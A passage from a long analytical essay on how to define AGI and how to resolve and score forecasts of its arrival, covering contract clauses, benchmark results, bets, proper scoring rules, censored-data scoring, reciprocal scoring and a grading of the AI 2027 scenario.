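Naming a judge is simple, and a judge can weigh all the evidence at once, but the forecast then depends on the judge as well as on the AI. A forecaster who gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving by 2030, and a one-in-four chance that Bostrom would say so by then if it did, should answer 1%. Bostrom could also change his standards, decline to comment or die. He would be 127 in 2100, so either the question needs a substitute judge or the forecasters who gave 75% were answering a different question.

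After the tournament, the organisers asked participants about AGI, which they defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%. Those who had also answered the Bostrom question had given 21% for 2050, even though that date is twenty years earlier. A stricter definition in the later survey might explain the difference, but the superforecasters' answers were inconsistent even within that survey. About 26% of them gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by 2072. A difference of several percentage points between two AGI forecasts may therefore come from the wording of the questions.

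### What a company would give up

The AI Futures Project defines AC and SAR by whether a company would rather give up its human staff or its AI. This test works even when nobody can list all the tasks involved, because the people choosing know which help matters.

The test is easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose a company produces 100 units of code a month with engineers and AI together, 20 with engineers alone and 30 with AI alone. It would rather keep the AI than the engineers, so by this test it has an AC. Yet if it fired the engineers, it would lose 70% of its output. Todd describes an AC as able to "fully automate" the company's coding and replace its whole engineering staff. 30 units would be far too little to meet that description, so two people could disagree about whether the same company had reached the milestone.

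A company is unlikely to actually face the choice, so somebody has to ask its staff what they would do. The closest example is the survey of OpenAI's researchers about giving up headcount. Outsiders can't easily check such answers. A company might also exaggerate the value of its AI when talking to investors, or play it down when talking to regulators.

TED-AI involves no such choice, but its comparison with top experts raises the same measurement problem as LEAP's definition, though TED-AI has no cost limit. The AI Futures Project regards TED-AI as AGI, while Mowshowitz calls both SAR and TED-AI superintelligence. A forecast of "AGI in 2028" from the AI Futures Project and one of "superintelligence in 2028" from Mowshowitz could therefore be the same forecast.

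### The OpenAI–Microsoft contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording over time in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. According to documents reported in 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would mean systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

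A profit threshold is easy to check, but it measures commercial success rather than general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A laboratory could also build AGI without reaching the threshold, if it kept the system for its own research.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from verification and Microsoft stood to lose, which was a good reason for the panel to be independent.

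The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026, both companies said the definition and process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. According to Microsoft's announcement, the payments will now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. A forecast that relied on the panel's verdict would then have had no panel to resolve it.

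The change also makes Brockman's remarks less informative. Before April, a formal declaration of AGI would have led experts to examine the claim, and OpenAI would have risked an embarrassing rejection. By September, OpenAI could welcome everyone to the AGI era without facing that review or risking a rejection.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score an AI out of ten on each of ten abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

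| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Because the ten scores are added, an AI can lack one ability entirely and still get 90 points. The paper warns that if the missing ability were long-term memory, the AI would have a kind of amnesia that made it far less capable than its score suggested. Multiplying the scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because each scores zero on at least one ability. The paper weights the abilities equally but acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable. It recommends publishing all ten scores along with the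 total.

The method has no official grader. Anyone can grade a system, and readers decide whether to trust the grader. This makes it hard for a company to control the result, but a forecast of "a score of 100 by 2027" has to name a grader. The project's website still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a score for any 2026 model. In spring 2026 Todd doubted that GPT-5.4 would score 100, and guessed that even 100 might not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

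### Bets

To make a bet, both sides have to agree on its wording. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following a new film well enough to answer questions about it, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Others include converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

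At the end of 2025, Marcus estimated that AI systems had achieved at most four of the tasks, and possibly none. In September 2026, in remarks quoted on the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any. He has a stake in the answer. Within days, the AGI Society reports, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. This may be a counterexample to Marcus's claim, since it looks relevant to at least two of the tasks.

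Whether it counts depends on whether two different AIs can share the work and whether one success is enough, since one success doesn't show that Astra can formalise any proof it is given. A reader of Marcus's blog had noticed that the bet doesn't make clear whether an AI has to succeed repeatedly or only once. This matters for film comprehension, where an AI could succeed once by luck without being reliable.

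Kapor and Kurzweil were more careful about procedure in their bet on the Turing test, which runs until 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. The AGI Society lists evidence from earlier GPT models on Turing's test, but a short chat with an untrained judge is much easier to pass than these interviews. Kapor and Kurzweil each staked $10,000, with the winnings going to charity, so we can infer only that each man thought he was more likely than not to win.

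The odds people accept in a bet on AGI may not reveal their probabilities, because AGI may change what money is worth to them. Suppose a bettor expects a dollar to be worth a quarter as much to her after AGI, because goods will be plentiful or she may be dead. If she bets $100 at even odds that AGI will arrive, winning gives her $25 of present value and losing costs her $100. She breaks even when 25*p* = 100(1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability of AGI, so *p* = 80%. If she thinks AGI is 70% likely, she will refuse the bet even though it seems to favour her. Someone who expects AGI to destroy jobs might need money more afterwards and accept worse odds.

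One remedy is to pay the believer up front. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky must repay twice over, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Yudkowsky can spend the money while it is still useful, though Caplan has to trust him to repay it. The $100 billion threshold in OpenAI's contract had a similar flaw to a bet settled afterward, since money might stop mattering once AGI arrived. Willison quotes a joke by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence and pays its investors what it owes them just as this happens.

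### Why the criteria keep failing

People usually choose a test because passing it seems to require general ability, and then someone finds a way to pass without it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", often attributed to Steve Wozniak of Apple, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A robot built only to make coffee could pass.

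ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, to prevent this. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for keeping track of a game's rules.

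This is real progress in learning new things, but ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI. The same model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. The near-perfect score also shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. None of the best models could do this benchmark in spring, but by autumn it could hardly distinguish the next model from Astra. If someone had bet on a score of 90% without specifying the software, both sides could now claim to have won.

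Uneven ability makes the required success rate important. Huxiu reports that Astra can work on its own for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80%. Many jobs, such as accounting, need a success rate above 80%.

Definitions also change when somebody gets close to meeting them. OpenAI went from the charter's definition to a profit target, then to an expert panel, and then to Brockman's spiritual concept. Critics are also accused of changing definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, answered Huang by citing the tasks from his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. The complaint is only half fair, because Marcus agreed to those tasks ten months before the paper came out and so didn't invent them in response to Astra. But he has now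 endorsed two standards of quite different difficulty, and readers need to know which one he means when he predicts that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027.

People who use different thresholds for AGI will disagree about any system that falls between them, and may go on disagreeing long after it has changed the economy. So the disagreement over whether AGI is here doesn't prove that it isn't, contrary to Huxiu's argument that nobody would dispute real AGI.

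### "AGI 2027" and the systems of December 2026

The State of AI Report will grade its "AGI 2027" prediction itself, and even the deadline is unclear. The 2026 edition had to grade a prediction about the November elections before they took place. If the 2027 edition also appears in the autumn, it may have to grade "AGI 2027" months before the year ends.

Here is how four of the criteria apply to the AI systems of December 2026.

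| Criterion | Verdict | Deciding fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer declares AGI | Yes, loosely | Brockman's remarks about Astra |
| Metaculus's weakly general AI | Undecided | The question was still open in autumn |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score of 100 | No | Weak long-term memory |
| LEAP's definition | No | Failures at long, messy work |

The 2025 contract required OpenAI to declare AGI first, and a panel would then review the declaration. Brockman told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A strict judge might not accept this as a declaration by OpenAI, because he was giving his personal opinion.

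Of the four tests for weakly general AI, models have handled the pronoun test and the SAT for years. Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that the 1980s Atari game shouldn't be much of an obstacle. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the Turing test and whether anyone will put one system through all four.

Nobody has published an official score for Astra on the ten abilities, but Huxiu notes that Astra doesn't keep the notation it invents, so it can't build on that notation in later tasks. If Astra still scores zero for storing memories, its total can't exceed 90.

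AI most clearly falls short of AGI under LEAP's definition, which requires it to do 90% of the tasks in every occupation. Claude Fable 5 completed only about 3% of month-long office projects in full. Newer models are better, but nothing suggests that they have closed a gap of that size.

The prediction's chances depend heavily on which of these verdicts is used. If a declaration is enough, AGI came in 2026 and "AGI 2027" named the wrong year. If the test is Metaculus's weaker question, the prediction has a reasonable chance, since the median date is September 2027. If LEAP's panel decides, the experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039, and far less by the end of 2027. The State of AI Report could choose any of these after the event and defend its choice.

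### Writing a claim that can be settled

A better version of the prediction might read: "By the end of 31 December 2027 (UTC), one AI system on public sale will beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of 200 office tasks, drawn from 40 occupations and sealed today. Three named judges with no stake in the result will compare the work without knowing who did it. The AI may cost at most five times as much as the professional. I give this a 20% probability." People could agree on whether this came true even if they disagreed about whether 200 tasks amount to AGI.

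Anyone writing such a claim should:

1. Say whether one system must do everything, whether unreleased models count, and which tools and software the system may use.
2. List the tasks, or fix a way of sampling them, and name the people whose performance sets the standard and the year it comes from.
3. Set the success rate, the number of attempts and the maximum cost.
4. Give a deadline to the day, and decide whether it applies to the ability, its announcement or the judges' verdict.
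5. Choose judges who gain nothing from either answer, with substitutes in case they drop out.
6. Arrange for someone to run the test, and name a replacement in case it goes out of use.
7. Decide what happens if governments or companies deliberately slow AI down.
8. State a probability, then publish the text and leave it alone.

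## Scoring a date forecast before and after the date

Scoring a single probability takes one line of arithmetic once people agree on whether the event happened. Scoring a forecast that spreads its probability over many years takes a little more. Scoring a forecast before AGI arrives is harder, but that is when readers usually want a score, and some forecasts are about dates decades away.

### Yes-or-no forecasts

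Suppose two forecasters agree on what would count as AGI. One gives it a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the other gives it 10%. The usual ways to score them are the Brier score and the log score. If *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if AGI arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't, then:

- Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²
- Log score = ln *p* if AGI arrives in time, and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

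A lower Brier score is better. A higher log score is better, and the best possible is 0.

| Forecast | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Log if yes | Log if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | −0.43 | −1.05 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating her true belief (Gneiting and Raftery 2004, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). If she believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). She can't change *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is smallest when *q* = *p*. Her expected log score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which rises with *q* until *q* = *p* and then falls, so it is also best when *q* = *p*.

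Some scoring rules that look fair are not proper. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the correct answer. If she believes 65% and says so, she expects 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.545. If she says 100%, she expects 0.65. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a similar example with a fair die, where a forecast of 5% for a six scores better on average than the true one in six. Counting hits and misses has a related flaw, since forecasts of 51% and 100% get the same credit.

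The Brier and log scores differ most in how heavily they penalize a confident error. Someone who lowers her probability of AGI by the end of 2027 from 1% to 0.1% gains almost nothing under either rule if AGI doesn't arrive. If it does, her Brier score worsens only from 0.980 to 0.998, but her log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. A forecast of 0% would score minus infinity, and no later success could offset it. Metaculus avoids this by restricting yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

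The Brier and log scores can disagree about which forecaster did better. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten events a 1% chance, another gives each a 20% chance, and one of the ten happens. The forecaster who said 1% has a slightly better average Brier score (0.098 against 0.100), but the one who said 20% has a clearly better average log score (−0.36 against −0.47). The Brier score depends on how many percentage points each forecast was from the 10% of events that happened, and the forecasters were off by similar amounts, 9 and 10 points. The log score depends on ratios, and 1% is too low by a factor of ten, while 20% is too high by a factor of only two.

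The log score is usually more useful for AGI, because people might reasonably prepare for a 10% chance in ways they wouldn't for a 1% chance. Metaculus similarly prefers it because it is more sensitive to differences below 10% and above 90%. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, the forecaster who said 65% gave that outcome 6.5 times the probability that the one who said 10% did. If it doesn't, the forecaster who said 10% gave that outcome 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6, times the probability that the other did.

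### Whole date distributions

A yes-or-no question with a deadline at the end of 2027 treats an arrival in January 2028 the same as one in 2060. Scoring the whole date distribution avoids this. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the year in which AGI arrived. If the forecast is a smooth curve, the score uses the height of the curve at the arrival date instead. That height can exceed 1, so the score can be positive.

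The other common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))² d*t*

Here *F*(*t*) is the probability the forecaster gave to AGI arriving by time *t*, and *H*(*t*) is 0 before AGI arrives and 1 afterwards. The formula adds up the Brier score for "has AGI arrived by *t*?" over every possible *t*. The score is in years, and lower is better. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the score is the number of years between that date and AGI's arrival.

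Suppose one person says that AGI will certainly arrive at the end of 2027, and a second gives 20% each to the ends of 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2031. If AGI arrives at the end of 2030, the first person's CRPS is 3 years. The second person's probability that AGI had already arrived was 20% during 2028, 40% during 2029, 60% during 2030, and 80% during 2031, after AGI had arrived. Their CRPS is 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6² + (0.8 − 1)², or 0.6 years. If AGI instead arrives at the end of 2027, the first person scores a perfect 0 and the second scores 1.2 years.

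Unlike the log score, the CRPS gives credit for near misses. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2030, and two forecasters each gave that date 5%. One put the other 95% on the end of 2029, and the other put it on the end of 2060. Their log scores are equal, but their CRPS values are 0.9 and 27 years. Gneiting and Raftery report that statisticians disagree about whether near misses should get credit. José Bernardo argued that only the probability near the true value should count, whereas atmospheric scientists wanted scores that depend on distance. There is a good case for crediting near misses in AGI forecasts, because reasonable judges could easily date its arrival a year apart.

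If a forecaster gives a 16% chance that AGI will never arrive and AGI then arrives, *F* never rises above 84% and the CRPS integral is infinite. The scorer therefore has to fix an end date in advance, such as 2050, and integrate only up to that date.

### Scoring while AGI has not arrived

A forecast that AGI will arrive in some future year also implies a probability that it would not have arrived by now. Statisticians who study survival times face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they call such cases right-censored. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives a general solution, which is to reduce the forecast to what an observer could have seen by now and score that. This combines all the probability after today into a single outcome, "not yet". The log score of a pending forecast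 is then the logarithm of the probability of "not yet".

Suppose three forecasts were made at the start of 2023. For each year that begins without AGI, forecast A gives a 25% chance that it arrives that year, B gives 10% and C gives 3%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, A will have given that outcome a probability of 0.75⁴, or 0.316, compared with 0.656 for B and 0.885 for C. C's probability is only 2.8 times A's, even though A's yearly chance of AGI is about eight times C's.

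If AGI then arrives in 2027, A will have given that outcome a probability of 0.316 × 0.25 = 0.079, compared with 0.066 for B and 0.027 for C. A is now ahead of C by a factor of 3 and ahead of B by a factor of only 1.2, so AGI's arrival in that one year outweighs the previous four years of evidence for C.

Now add D, who put 60% on 2027 alone, 5% on each of the four years before it, and 20% on everything later.

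| Outcome | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AGI by the end of 2026 | 0.316 | 0.656 | 0.885 | 0.800 |
| AGI arrives in 2027 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.027 | 0.600 |
| No AGI by the end of 2027 | 0.237 | 0.590 | 0.859 | 0.200 |

At the end of 2026, D scores about the same as C, because both forecast that AGI probably wouldn't arrive in the first four years. If AGI arrives in 2027, D beats A by a factor of 7.6 and C by a factor of 23. If it doesn't, D falls to last place, slightly behind A and behind C by a factor of 4.3.

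One arrival date therefore says little about which of several broad forecasts was best, but a lot about a sharp one. Waiting is also a slow way to tell broad forecasts apart. It would take nine years without AGI for C to lead A by ten to one, and 31 years for C to lead B by as much. (How far such a lead should change anyone's trust depends partly on what they thought of the forecasters beforehand.)

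Scores reflect D's sharpness only if the scorer asks which year AGI will arrive. A had given 76% to AGI by the end of 2027, and D had given 80%. If AGI arrives in 2027, their Brier scores on a yes-or-no question with that deadline would be 0.056 and 0.040. Those scores are close, although only D had picked out the year.

Shane Legg's forecast shows the same pattern over a longer period. His curve from the end of 2011 gave roughly a 55% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2026. A sceptic who gave AGI a 2% chance each year would have put that at 74%. After fifteen years without AGI, the sceptic would lead by a factor of only 1.3. But Legg's curve put about 7% on 2027, compared with the sceptic's 1.5%, so an arrival that year would put Legg ahead by a factor of nearly five.

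A pending score can't test what a forecaster said about future years. Two people who agreed about every year up to 2026 have identical scores today, even if one expects AGI in 2027 and the other in 2090. Using the forecaster's own probabilities to fill in the remaining years would mean grading the forecast partly against itself. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, methods that did something similar could rank a wrong forecast above the true distribution.

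### Forecasts that change over time

When a forecaster has revised a forecast several times, the standard method is to score the version that stood on each day and average the scores over all the days. Metaculus does the same but measures time to the second, and a forecast stands until the forecaster changes it.

Suppose the question "AGI by the end of 2027?" opens at the start of 2024, and AGI arrives on the last day of 2027. Eve and Frank give a probability each year, but Grace gives none until 2027.

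| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Brier, last version | Brier, averaged over stated years | Brier, averaged with silence as 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eve | 10% | 10% | 30% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Frank | 50% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Grace | – | – | – | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Eve's last version scores better than Frank's. But for three years, anyone who listened to Frank would have been better prepared, and his better average score reflects that. Comparing only last versions is misleading because everyone has better information near the end, and the forecaster who revises latest has the most.

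Averaging only over the years in which someone made a forecast lets people improve their score by waiting, which is why Grace has the best score in that column. Most research on forecasting tournaments has scored people this way, according to *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025). One remedy is to count a missing forecast as 50%, which puts Grace behind Frank. But 50% is arbitrary. If AGI arrived after everyone else had given it 5%, someone who had made no forecast would score better than all of them.

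Schuler and colleagues also propose giving later days more weight. They argue that forecasting gets easier as evidence accumulates, so late errors are less excusable, and that someone who was right early but wrong late was probably lucky. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four years, Frank scores 0.14, Grace 0.15 and Eve 0.39, so the order stays the same.

They tested the idea on a tournament with 9,694 forecasters and 498 geopolitical questions. Training people in probability and putting them in teams improved the ordinary Brier score, but not the scores that took timing into account, so the choice of score changed some conclusions about forecasting. But most of the difference came from counting the days without a forecast. Once those days were treated as forecasts of 50%, the scores with and without extra weight on later days agreed almost perfectly. In their simulations, the weighted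 scores lost their advantage when skill was unrelated to forecasting early.

Equal weights seem the better default for AGI. People who have to plan for it need warning years ahead, and extra weight on the last months would mostly reward forecasters for noticing what everyone could see by then.

Questions that can resolve early need one more correction. "AGI by the end of 2030?" can resolve yes on any day but no only at the deadline. Suppose it opens at the start of 2027, and a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive at the end of that year and no chance that it will arrive in the following three years. If the average stops when the question resolves, her forecast for 2027 makes up all of her score if the answer is yes, but only a quarter of it if the answer is no. Under the log score, she therefore does best by saying 50% instead of 20%. Metaculus removes this incentive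 by giving everyone zero for the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date, and including those days in the average.

A scorer also has to check each version of a forecast against its own deadlines, because checking only the year ahead can miss a predicted date that keeps receding. Suppose somebody announces every January that AGI has a 2% chance of arriving that year and a 60% chance of arriving within three. After four years without AGI, the forecasts for the year ahead have a combined probability of 0.98⁴, or 0.92, which is better than C's. But the forecasts made in January 2023 and January 2024 also gave 60% to arrival by the end of 2025 and 2026 respectively, and each earns a poor Brier score of 0.36.

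### Why the questions that resolve first mislead

Judging forecasters of AI dates only by the predictions that have already resolved gives a biased result. A question about when something will happen resolves only when it happens, so the early resolutions are mostly events that came sooner than expected. Suppose forecasters are perfectly calibrated about 100 developments, each equally likely to come in any of the next ten years. After two years about 20 will have happened, all of them well before their median dates. Someone who looked only at those 20 would wrongly conclude that the forecasters had badly underestimated the pace of progress.

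The early record on Metaculus looked just like this. By July 2021, seven of its 41 questions about when some AI development would happen had resolved, and six of the seven developments had come earlier than the community's median date. Counting the unresolved questions as well gives a different picture:

| Community's chance of resolution by then | Questions | Resolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
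| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

If the community had been well calibrated, between six and nine of the eleven questions in the top three rows should have resolved, but only four did. So forecasters had, if anything, expected AI to move faster than it did. Eleven questions are too few to show much, though, and at least one of those still open should arguably have resolved. The result was similar for yes-or-no questions with short deadlines, which don't have this selection problem. Their median forecasts implied that about 17 developments would happen in time, and 11 did.

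Two years later the results were more mixed. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker that had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Many were about quantities, such as a benchmark score or the number of papers published by a given date, so fast progress did not make them resolve sooner. The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this kind on Metaculus. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over the whole range would score 0. If the scores use natural logarithms, the AI forecasts on average gave the true answer about twice the probability that an even spread would, compared with nearly nine times for the site as a whole.

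That is a poor result, but it doesn't show that AI is always so hard to forecast. On an earlier set of eleven numerical AI questions, a group of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766. Open Philanthropy found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers. Most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are evidence about an earlier period of AI.

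Newer results suggest larger underestimates. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. One question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%. Both forecasts were misses, but if AI had fallen short that summer, the question would have stayed open and nobody would have gained much credit for expecting a long wait. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

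The remedy is to score every question on a date chosen in advance and give each open question its pending score. A forecaster who gave "no gold medal yet" a 97.7% chance would then get a small credit each time such a forecast held and a large penalty when one failed.

Even this can go wrong if a question ends for a reason related to its answer. Jonkers and colleagues assume that, given the known circumstances, when observation stops carries no information about when the event would have happened. AI questions often break that assumption. If a benchmark's organisers retire it because models have nearly mastered it, the question ends just before the event would have happened, and forecasters who expected a long wait get undeserved credit.

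A deliberate slowdown would cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. If governments imposed a pause in 2028, it would seem fair to score forecasts that assume no slowdown only up to that day, but governments are most likely to impose a pause when AGI looks close. Forecasters who expected AGI in 2029 would lose points for the years of waiting and have no chance to regain them.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

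Some forecasts won't have an outcome in time to be useful. A person who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2060 can't be rewarded for accuracy in 2027, and their pending score will be of little use for decades. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying forecasters to predict one another. Organisers split people with strong records into two teams that can't communicate, and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median. The best way to predict the other team's answer is to work out the truth, provided everyone expects that team to work hard and report honestly.

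They tested this in June 2021 on questions that would resolve within a month, about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win $100 for a good Brier score, and a second could win it for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third, a control group, entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

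| Group | Error of the median forecast | Error of the whole distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against the real outcome on median forecasts. It did slightly but significantly worse on whole distributions, which matters for AGI dates because much of the disagreement is about the tails. The experiment also tested an easier task than forecasting AGI. The superforecasters on the panel had years of feedback on similar short-range questions, so the people predicting their answers had good reason to expect those answers to be accurate.

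In *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study with 894 participants, comparing people's forecasts with those of their peers identified skilled forecasters more efficiently than comparing them with outcomes, because a single outcome is noisy. An event with a true probability of 70% fails to happen 30% of the time, and a forecaster who said 70% then looks worse than one who said 40%. A good crowd's forecast would be near 70% whether or not the event happened. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes related methods that build a stand-in for the outcome from everyone's forecasts and apply an ordinary scoring rule to it. These scores reflect accuracy only if the stand-in is unbiased.

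Karger and colleagues acknowledge several ways forecasters could do well without being accurate. If everybody expects the others to be lazy, they can all submit the first number they find and all win. Friends on opposite teams could agree on answers. A forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't has an incentive to ignore it, though this matters less with large teams. If each member of a team of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding that information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.

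The more serious problem for AGI forecasts is that reciprocal scoring can't detect an error both teams share. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of experienced forecasters predict American COVID-19 deaths under various policies. The teams agreed closely on how the policies ranked, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. The actual number was within the range they thought possible, but no one could have told from their agreement that the median was about 99,000 too low.

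A forecaster who expects such an error has little reason to report it. Suppose she gives AGI a 70% chance by 2035, expects the other team's median to be 30%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about stating the truth. If her losses grow with the square of the gap between her answer and each of those figures, as in Karger and colleagues' model, her best answer is (70% + 3 × 30%)/4, or 40%. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

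The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants who were strongly worried about AI risk overestimated how worried the others were. That error lowers a reciprocal score whether or not the worry is justified. If the olympiad question had used the same method, a mathematician who privately gave AI a 40% chance of gold by 2025 would have done best to guess the superforecasters' answer, which was about 2%.

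## Grading the smaller predictions made along the way

Many forecasts of AGI include smaller predictions about benchmark scores, company revenue or what AI products will do. These fall due much sooner, so readers can grade them without waiting for AGI. *AI 2027* is the best example because it gives dates and numbers, its authors have graded it twice, and outsiders have graded it too.

### How to grade a schedule

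A grader who already knows the results can flatter a forecaster, or be unfair to one, just by choosing which claims to include. It is safer to work in this order:

1. List every claim in the text that could turn out false, before checking any of them.
2. Decide how much each claim will count.
3. Write down what a baseline such as "the trend continues" would have predicted.
4. Have somebody other than the author give the grades, and let the author reply.

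Marking each claim as a hit or a miss wastes information when the forecast is a schedule, since a prediction that comes true a month late is much better than one that comes true five years late. The AI Futures Project therefore converts each numerical result into a pace multiplier:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time the world took to reach it

A pace of 1 means events are happening on schedule, and 0.5 means they are happening half as fast as predicted. In *AI 2027*, which starts in April 2025, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June, two to three months into the story. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so the pace was between a third and a half. The authors' estimate is 0.44.

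### *AI 2027* at the end of 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario against what had happened by the end of 2025. They concluded that progress on the numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, but the individual results varied widely.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 0.2 |
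| 80% time horizon | Growth along a curve | Depends on the curve | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
| Speed-up of AI research | Rising through 2025 | Lower than expected | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly on schedule | Near 1 |

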